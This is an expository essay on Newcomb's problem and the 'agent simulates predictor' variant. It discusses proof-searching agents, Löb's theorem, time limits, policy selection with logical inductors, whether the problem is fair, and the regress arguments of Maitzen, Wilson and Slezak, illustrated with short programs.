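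A finds no proof that either action earns $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take that action, and S would have proved something false, because the predictor fills the box only after finding a proof that A returns ONE. The weaker agent takes one box and gets the million without needing to know what TWO would have earned.

The stronger agent can find the weaker agent's proof about ONE only if it doesn't also work out the predictor's forecast. Its search covers every proof the weaker agent could use, but also the proof that the box is empty.

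### An answer that comes too late

Time limits cause trouble even for an agent that never learns the forecast. Take JGWeissman's time-limited predictor again, and let it fill the box only if it sees A return ONE within *T* steps. Suppose A is the conditional simulator and needs 100 steps: 40 for each of the two altered copies of U, and 20 for making the copies and comparing the results.

In the altered copy for ONE, the predictor runs the bare action ONE in place of A. That takes a single step, so the predictor fills the box and the copy returns 1,000,000. In the copy for TWO, the box stays empty and the copy returns 1,000, so A returns ONE. If *T* is 50, however, the real predictor stops running A halfway through this calculation.

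| Program | Steps needed | What the predictor sees in 50 steps | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return ONE` | 1 | ONE | $1,000,000 |
| `return TWO` | 1 | TWO | $1,000 |
| Conditional simulator | 100 | no answer | $0 |

A calculated that its action would yield $1,000,000, but it received nothing. That couldn't happen in the original U, where only the value of a call mattered. With a time limit, the call's duration matters too, and the replacement removes that duration.

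A could add its own running time to each altered copy. It would then correctly calculate $0 for ONE and $1,000 for TWO, and take both boxes. A would gain $1,000 this way but still wouldn't get the million, because it would need 100 steps to reach any decision, which exceeds the predictor's 50-step limit.

An agent that searches for proofs can be too slow even when the predictor's step limit, *T*, is enormous. A proof about this predictor has to contain *T*. If *T* is a random number with 100 digits, writing it down takes about 332 bits, and there are roughly 10<sup>100</sup> strings of that length. An agent that tries every possible proof in order of length will therefore run past the limit before it reaches one that contains *T*. A larger random limit doesn't help, because the proof gets longer with it.

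This obstacle applies to exhaustive search. An agent that already had a good idea of the proof could write it down directly. Even an exhaustive search can finish in time, provided the agent can also prove a bound on its own running time, because a limit as large as 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup> takes only a few symbols to write.

The halting-oracle agent with the chicken rule works well under time limits if the predictor can run the agent's oracle queries. The agent makes at most ten queries before it returns, however long the proofs are. If *T* is large enough for the predictor to simulate this, S can prove that the predictor will determine A's action, and A takes one box.

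### Waiting for a proof that never comes

The same agent fails against a predictor that uses the halting oracle to check whether S proves that A returns ONE, and fills the box only if S does. The chicken rule prevents such a proof if S is sound, so the box is empty whatever A does. A longer search wouldn't help, since the oracle already covers proofs of every length.

A doesn't even collect the $1,000, because it finds no provable value for TWO and gives up. S can't prove that the box is full, because the box is empty. S can't prove that the box is empty either, because proving that S fails to prove something would amount to proving S's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

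Being unpredictable in S cost A nothing when the predictor ran A. Against a predictor that relies on S, it costs the million.

The simple agent that takes ONE exactly when S proves that ONE yields $1,000,000 does better here.

1. Suppose S proves that this agent returns ONE. Then the predictor fills the box, and S can verify this.
2. So S proves that ONE yields $1,000,000, and the agent returns ONE.
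3. S can carry out both steps itself. It therefore proves "if S proves that the agent returns ONE, then the agent returns ONE".
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves that the agent returns ONE. The predictor fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

This is how two FairBots cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adapts Löb's theorem to programs with limited proof searches, so the method doesn't need an oracle. But the agent succeeds partly because it never checks what TWO would earn. If the box were full regardless of the agent's action, the agent would still take ONE and give up $1,000.

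### Stronger axioms or more computing power

One proof-searching program can be stronger than another because it starts from stronger axioms or because it can compute more of their consequences. In *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* (2015), which writes up an idea of Jessica Taylor's, the LessWrong user orthonormal gives the agent one of these advantages and the predictor the other, then swaps them.

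One side reasons in set theory and has an ordinary halting oracle. The other reasons in Peano arithmetic plus every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property", where a computer can check the property for any single number. "This program never halts" is such a statement, because for each *n* a computer can check that the program is still running after *n* steps. The added statements contain the same information as a halting oracle. To find out what follows from them, this side needs a second-level oracle, which determines whether programs with a halting oracle halt.

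Set theory proves that the extended arithmetic is sound and that it settles every question about what the side with the ordinary oracle will do. The swap then determines who gets the million.

| Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory, ordinary oracle | Extended arithmetic, second-level oracle | takes ONE, gets $1,000,000 |
| Extended arithmetic, second-level oracle | Set theory, ordinary oracle | takes TWO, gets $1,000 |

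In the first row, the agent can't compute the forecast, but its axioms imply that the forecast will match its action. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, finds none, and then finds that ONE yields $1,000,000. The predictor is powerful enough to determine that the agent takes ONE. orthonormal calls this case "agent trusts predictor".

In the second row, the agent can determine the forecast, so it takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. The predictor's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. An earlier version by orthonormal gets the same two results by giving one side a halting oracle and the other a bounded search.

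The successful case is a sound model of an agent that takes one box for the right reason, but it doesn't solve Drescher's problem, in which the predictor has more computing power than the agent. The agent in the second row takes both boxes because it treats the forecast as settled, and the predictor forecast this choice because it could prove the agent would make it. One could argue that the agent has no reason to trust the forecast, since its axioms can't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but that is a weak defence when the agent already knows which forecast the predictor made.

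### Choosing a policy before using full power

If learning the forecast hurts the agent, the agent could decide how to use the forecast before learning it. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, builds such an agent using a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The inductor treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits.

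The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that maps whatever the agent learns later to an action. It then runs the inductor for much longer and lets the policy choose the action. In terms of the four response functions, the agent compares "always ONE" with "always TWO" early on, while the forecast is still uncertain, and finds that "always ONE" goes with a full box. Even if the agent later learns that the box is full, the policy still returns ONE.

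This works if the predictor has enough time to follow the early stage. Suppose the agent chooses its policy after running the inductor for *f* steps, the predictor runs the inductor for *g* steps, and the agent has *n* steps in all, with *f* much smaller than *g* and *g* smaller than *n*. The predictor can then work out which policy the agent chose, even though it can't follow the agent's later computation. The agent can still see exactly what the predictor does, but this no longer lowers its payoff.

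The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence in ONE, the agent should always choose ONE. If it puts in the whole million once its confidence exceeds 95 per cent, the agent can choose ONE with a probability just above 95 per cent. The rest of the time, the agent takes both boxes and gets an extra $1,000, which adds almost $50 to its average payoff.

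Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" and objects to its dependence on the choice of *f*. An agent that chooses its policy too early may pick a foolish one because its probabilities are still poor, while one that chooses too late already knows the forecast. Someone who knows the problem in advance can choose a suitable *f*, but Demski offers no rule for doing so in general. The results also hold only in the long run, as *n* grows, and a slowly growing *f* makes the agent take longer to reach sensible policies. Once the agent has chosen a policy, it can't keep thinking to find a better one unless the policy allows this.

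Another problem seems to remain whatever *f* is. Learning agents occasionally take an action as an experiment, to find out how good it is. In this problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses as an experiment. Crossing for any other reason is safe. Demski sketches an argument from Löb's theorem that the agent will still conclude that crossing is bad. If the agent could prove that crossing is bad, it would cross only as an experiment, and so crossing would be bad. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing is bad. A smaller *f* delays this proof, but the early stage eventually finds it as long as *f* keeps growing. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail.

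The trick is also hard to reproduce with proofs alone. An agent that always stopped its search early would get the million in Drescher's problem, but it would do badly on problems where thinking longer helps. To know when to stop, the agent would need to find a time when the predictor could still prove the agent's action if the agent acted at once, and when the agent could already prove that the predictor won't reach a false conclusion. The bounded form of Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that both conditions hold at the same time. A logical inductor is less constrained, because it can learn from experience to trust a stronger system without a proof that the system is sound.

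### Staying predictable on purpose

A more direct proposal is to let the agent choose whether to be predictable. The agent works out how its winnings depend on its action and on how long it takes to decide. In the timed example with *T* = 50, returning ONE within 50 steps yields $1,000,000, returning ONE after that yields nothing, and returning TWO yields $1,000 at any time. An agent that notices this by step 30 can return ONE immediately.

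However, the method works only if the agent can recognise the problem soon enough. The conditional simulator in the table above needs 100 steps, so it doesn't notice in time. A programmer could add a short check at the beginning that returns ONE if there is a time limit. But the check would also return ONE in a world where the time limit doesn't affect the money, and there the agent would lose $1,000.

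In the version with long proofs, the agent has to avoid acting on the long proofs it finds. It could prove early on that any decision based on a proof longer than *N* leads to an empty box, and then ignore such proofs. The ordinary proof-searching agent may well prove that using long proofs leads to an empty box, but it can't then ignore them, because its code only chooses between ONE and TWO.

Being predictable can also hurt the agent. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who can foresee the agent's move wins every time. The agent therefore needs to be predictable to a predictor that will fill a box, but unpredictable to an opponent that will exploit it. The chicken rule makes the agent unpredictable to S in both cases. A policy chosen early could treat the two cases differently, but the agent would have to tell them apart using only its early, unreliable beliefs.

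### Whether the problem is fair

Yudkowsky and Soares defended Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to the agent's decision. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem* (Leong, 2018) asks whether this defence covers Drescher's version. Leong doubts it, because the predictor can forecast only agents below a certain level of complexity, so the agent's algorithm matters as well as its decision.

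The timed predictor supports this. `return ONE` and the conditional simulator both return ONE, and both would do so whichever forecast they discovered. Yet `return ONE` gets $1,000,000 and the simulator gets nothing. The timed problem is therefore unfair by the standard that U should depend only on the value A returns.

One participant in the discussion instead considered a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. On this view, Drescher's problem is a simplified form of bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gram_Stone, 2015) quotes the bargaining game that Soares and Fallenstein used. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

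A human plays against an agent that predicts very well. The human can't predict the agent, but reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. The human therefore writes 9 and the agent writes 1, so the agent gets the smaller share despite being the better predictor. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

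Leong answered that this is what happens when agents interact. In some games, being too rational even gives the other players a reason to remove you. Real situations can be unfair, so resembling one doesn't make a problem fair in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares needed. They needed a class of problems broad enough to be interesting, in which a single algorithm could always get the best result.

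The other participant saw little use in defining such a class if it excluded problems that a better decision theory could solve. If one theory does well on problems like Drescher's and another does well on the rest, an agent could first identify which kind of problem it faces and then apply the right theory. Leong initially suspected that doing well on these problems would mean doing badly on others, but came to favour a similar scheme. However, identifying the problem takes computing time, and the scheme works only if the predictor can follow that part of the calculation too.

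Another participant in Leong's discussion had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Drescher's problem doesn't translate into any of them. The participant hadn't found a satisfactory class for programs without oracles and considered this an open question.

The best argument that the problem is fair uses a long series of games in which the predictor is a logical inductor, and both it and the agent can see the results of all earlier games. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the inductor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code looks like. The winnings then depend only on the policy. The predictor learns to leave the box empty for an agent that takes both boxes whenever it can foresee a full one, and to fill the box for an agent that takes ONE regardless.

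This makes the series fair, but it doesn't settle a single game against a predictor that has only the agent's code. A defender of the timed problem could count the time taken as part of the agent's behaviour, since a slow answer is different behaviour from a quick one, and plenty of ordinary tasks have deadlines. That defence is harder to give for a predictor that searches for short proofs. The agent that counts to 10<sup>100</sup> and returns ONE finds a full box, because there is a short proof that it returns ONE. An agent that runs an equally long calculation with no shortcut also returns ONE after the same number of steps, but it finds an empty box.

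## Whether the problem can be described in finitely many words

Every model so far starts from a finite description of Newcomb's problem. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that no such description exists, because trying to state the problem leads to a regress that would take infinitely many words to complete. Their argument does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, its method or the sums of money.

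1. What it is rational for an agent to do depends on what it believes. An agent that sees the boxes, but has no idea that the contents of the opaque one depend on a prediction, has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. TWO is then obviously right, and this isn't Newcomb's problem.
2. So the agent in Newcomb's problem must believe that the predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes it will take.
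3. "Will take" in which circumstances? They can't be those of step 1. The words must therefore mean "will take when it believes that the predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes it will take".
4. This longer phrase ends in the very words it was supposed to explain, so the same question comes up again. Each answer produces a longer phrase with the same ending, and this goes on forever.
5. Nobody can understand an infinitely long description, so nobody understands Newcomb's problem, and nobody can solve it.

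They see only one way to stop at step 3, which is to let "how many boxes it will take" mean "two boxes". But an agent that believes the predictor forecast TWO also believes the opaque box is empty, so TWO is again obviously right.

There is another option. Someone can believe that a bookmaker has forecast the winner of a race without knowing which horse the bookmaker named. Similarly, "how many boxes it will take" refers to an event, such as what the agent does in front of these boxes at noon. A good predictor has to allow for the agent's beliefs because they help cause that event, but we can say what the predictor forecast without listing those beliefs.

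Maitzen (2012) applies the same argument to a demon who tells you that he has predicted what you will eat for lunch. Maitzen reasons that once the demon has said this, he has really told you that he predicted what you will eat *given that he has told you*, which is different information, and so on. The second statement follows from the first together with the fact that the demon said it, but a consequence of a statement need not be part of its meaning.

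Maitzen and Wilson come close to conceding this when they discuss the prisoner's dilemma, where they find a similar regress. One player's payoff depends on whether the other cooperates, and a player cooperates only if she believes that her opponent will. So the payoff depends on whether the second player believes that the first believes that the second believes, and so on without end. In a note they grant that, given the rest of the game, this infinite statement follows from the finite statement that each player's payoff depends on whether she believes the other will cooperate. A person can surely understand the finite statement without thinking through the infinite one, just as she can understand that every whole number has a successor without listing the numbers.

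Their premise about cooperation is also weaker than it looks. They point out that if no rational player ever cooperates, it is trivially true that a rational player cooperates only if she believes her opponent will. It would be just as true that she cooperates only if the moon is made of cheese, and that wouldn't show that anyone's payoff depends on the moon.

The prisoner's dilemma involves a real regress, but it is in how the players decide rather than in how the game is described. Yudkowsky considers two agents, each of which wants to cooperate if it predicts that the other will, where the other's choice depends in turn on its prediction of the first, and so on. He ends the regress by having each agent expect the other to reason symmetrically, but he had no general method for asymmetrical games. Players can get stuck in this regress only if they already know what game they are playing.

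### Objections from probability, game theory and theology

Maitzen and Wilson first consider whether the problem needs a prediction. An agent could accept that the million is probably there given ONE and probably missing given TWO, and that its action causes neither. They reply that such beliefs need motivation, and that people who sympathise with taking one box don't sympathise with giving up smoking in cases like the lesion problem. They also think the regress returns, because a probability conditional on ONE is undefined if ONE has probability zero. A rational agent gives ONE a positive probability only if it accepts the conditional probabilities, but it can accept them only if they are defined, which requires ONE to have a positive probability.

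This is circular, but both requirements can be met at once. Suppose the agent gives ONE a probability of ½ and thinks the predictor is right nine times in ten. Then the forecast and the action are both ONE with probability 0.45 and both TWO with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05. The probability of a full box given ONE is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, and the other conditional probabilities are also well defined. If the agent is certain to take TWO, probabilities conditional on ONE are undefined. That is a serious difficulty for theories of deliberation, but it doesn't lengthen the description of the problem.

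An anonymous referee objected that all game theory is circular in this way. A player is rational if she chooses the best strategy on the assumption that her opponent is rational, and the opponent's rationality is defined the same way in terms of hers. Maitzen and Wilson answer that nobody could learn the meaning of "rational" from this definition. They are right, but game theorists don't need the definition, because they can check whether a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium without first defining "rational". Likewise, the equation *x* = 1 − *x* has *x* on both sides and can still be solved, with *x* = ½, and "the forecast equals the action" is a condition of the same kind.

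The last objection is that many people believe God foreknows what they will do, including what they will do given that they believe this, and they seem to understand what they believe. Maitzen and Wilson doubt that anyone obviously does, and note that philosophers have challenged the coherence of omniscience itself. Their reply works against this example, but a more ordinary one would make the objection stronger. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of how people will vote, and the voters read it. The voters understand what the forecast is about, even though the pollster may find it hard to allow for the effect of publication. If steps 3 and 4 were sound, no voter could understand it.

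### A description that contains itself

The program version provides a more direct test. U is a dozen lines long and refers to the agent by name. In the original U, A takes no input and returns the same value in all circumstances, so the question in step 3 doesn't arise. Maitzen and Wilson could fairly complain that this hides what the agent believes inside A's code. We can meet the complaint by making the agent's information an explicit input:

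```
def U():
    me = own_source()              # the text of U, by quining
    prediction = A(me)             # what A does when told all this
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == ONE else 0

    action = A(me)                 # A, told all this, chooses
    return opaque + (1000 if action == TWO else 0)
```

Both calls give A the complete text of U, so the forecast predicts what A does when it has been told about that same forecast. Maitzen and Wilson held that nobody could finish describing this situation, but the text of U describes it in a few lines.

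Replacing `me` with the text it stands for would never end, because that text itself contains `me`. U instead builds its text once per run and passes it to A. If A is a conditional simulator, it replaces both `A(me)` calls in the text with each action in turn, then halts and returns ONE as before.

This contradicts step 4, which assumes that the only way to describe circumstances that refer to themselves is to replace each reference with what it refers to. Maitzen and Wilson reject "those circumstances" as an answer because it doesn't specify which circumstances those are, but `me` in U stands for one definite string of characters. Defenders of ONE and TWO can read the same lines and still disagree about what A may hold fixed, so the finite description does not make TWO trivially correct.

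They could answer that a text can be finite without describing a situation we understand. Their own example is the Liar, "This sentence is false", which they think may express nothing although every word in it makes sense. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, strengthens this answer. Suppose that the only sentence on the blackboard in room 10 is "The sentence on the blackboard in room 10 is false". It picks itself out by a definite description, as `me` does. But its truth value depends on the truth value of the sentence on that blackboard, which is the same sentence, so any attempt to determine it is circular. Gaifman concludes that the sentence has no truth-conditions. The same goes for a version that ends in "is true", although that one leads to no contradiction.

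So a definite reference isn't enough. For a program, the corresponding question is whether each line receives a value, and we can answer it for U by following the run. If A is a conditional simulator, every line receives one. If A begins by running the text it receives, `prediction` depends on a second run of U, which depends on a third, and so on, so no line after that call ever receives a value. U is equally long in both cases, so its length can't cause this failure.

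Maitzen and Wilson could also object that A only manipulates characters and believes nothing. But we can give a person a printed sheet that describes the boxes and says a predictor has forecast how many a reader of this sheet will take. She can work out what each outcome pays, say what would count as a wrong forecast, and bet on whether the forecast was right. If she still doesn't understand her situation, the reason must be something other than the number of words.

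### Slezak's diagnosis

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, agrees with Maitzen and Wilson that Newcomb's problem has no right answer, but thinks they misunderstood why. He regards their regress as a symptom of a circularity that we can understand. On his view, the Liar is a paradox because we understand it, since it couldn't seem both true and false if it meant nothing.

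In *Rational Decision Theory* (1998), Slezak argues that an agent trying to anticipate the predictor is trying to anticipate its own decision, and that the predictor only makes this loop harder to see. He writes the agent's plan as "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts". Since a reliable demon predicts whatever the agent chooses, the plan amounts to "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose".

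He illustrates this with a simpler game with two boxes, X and Y. The predictor puts a million dollars in whichever box it expects the agent not to choose. An agent inclined towards X realises that the money will be in Y and switches to Y, then realises that the predictor will have foreseen the switch and switches back.

Slezak also observes that self-reference, as in "This sentence is true", doesn't create a paradox without negation. The X and Y game has both, but Newcomb's problem lacks the negation.

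| | Best action if the agent discovers a forecast of ONE (or X) | Best action if the agent discovers a forecast of TWO (or Y) | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | TWO, for $1,000 more | TWO, for $1,000 more | TWO |
| Slezak's boxes | Y, for $1,000,000 | X, for $1,000,000 | none |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that reasons by dominance therefore never has a reason to switch. Slezak's plan describes the diagonal agent, and the payoffs in Newcomb's problem give no reason to be one.

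Even the X and Y game can be written as a program without contradiction. The predictor runs the agent, so a deterministic agent gets $0 whether it picks X or Y. An agent that picks a box with a private coin toss wins half the time.

Gaifman describes a choice that does resemble the Liar. Adam may take one or both of two boxes containing $10 each, and a trustworthy Mr. Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box to earn the bonus would be rational, so it wouldn't earn the bonus. But if Adam concludes that taking both is the only rational choice, then taking one looks irrational, and the bonus seems available again. Gaifman's solution is that an agent can't use the promise in deliberating, so Adam should take both boxes and get $20. Newcomb's problem differs because its predictor responds only to which boxes the agent takes, not to whether the choice was rational.

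Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, tried to re-establish the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Graham Priest, who regards it as a dilemma of rationality. In an earlier paper, Burgess had treated a state of the agent's brain as the common cause of the forecast and the choice. Slezak objected that the only relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision, which the predictor can't scan in advance without backward causation. A scan of any earlier state leaves a gap in which the agent might change its mind. Whether or not this objection holds for brains, a deterministic program has no such gap, because A's source code exists before either call and determines the result of both.

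Slezak also proposed a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp pick up activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer could use that signal to fill the box or leave it empty. *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013) describes such an experiment as easy to carry out and as convincing support for his analysis. This conflicts with his earlier claim that the circumstances of the choice are logically impossible, since a logically impossible situation can't be set up in a laboratory. The experiment also fails Neal's test for a genuine Newcomb problem, because the computer makes its prediction after the person has started deliberating.

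### Naming a program and running it

A regress of description and a regress of execution both involve a program that refers to itself, but neither brings the other with it. Here is an agent that uses its own text and still halts:

```
def A():
    me = own_source()
    return ONE if number_of_lines(me) < 10 else TWO
```

Writing out `me` in full would never end, because each copy contains another `me` to write out. A counts the lines of its text without expanding `me`, finds fewer than ten, and returns ONE.

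If the last line is instead `return run(me)`, the program is just as short and refers to itself in the same way, but it starts a regress of execution and never returns. A program can also run forever without referring to itself, for example by repeating an empty loop.
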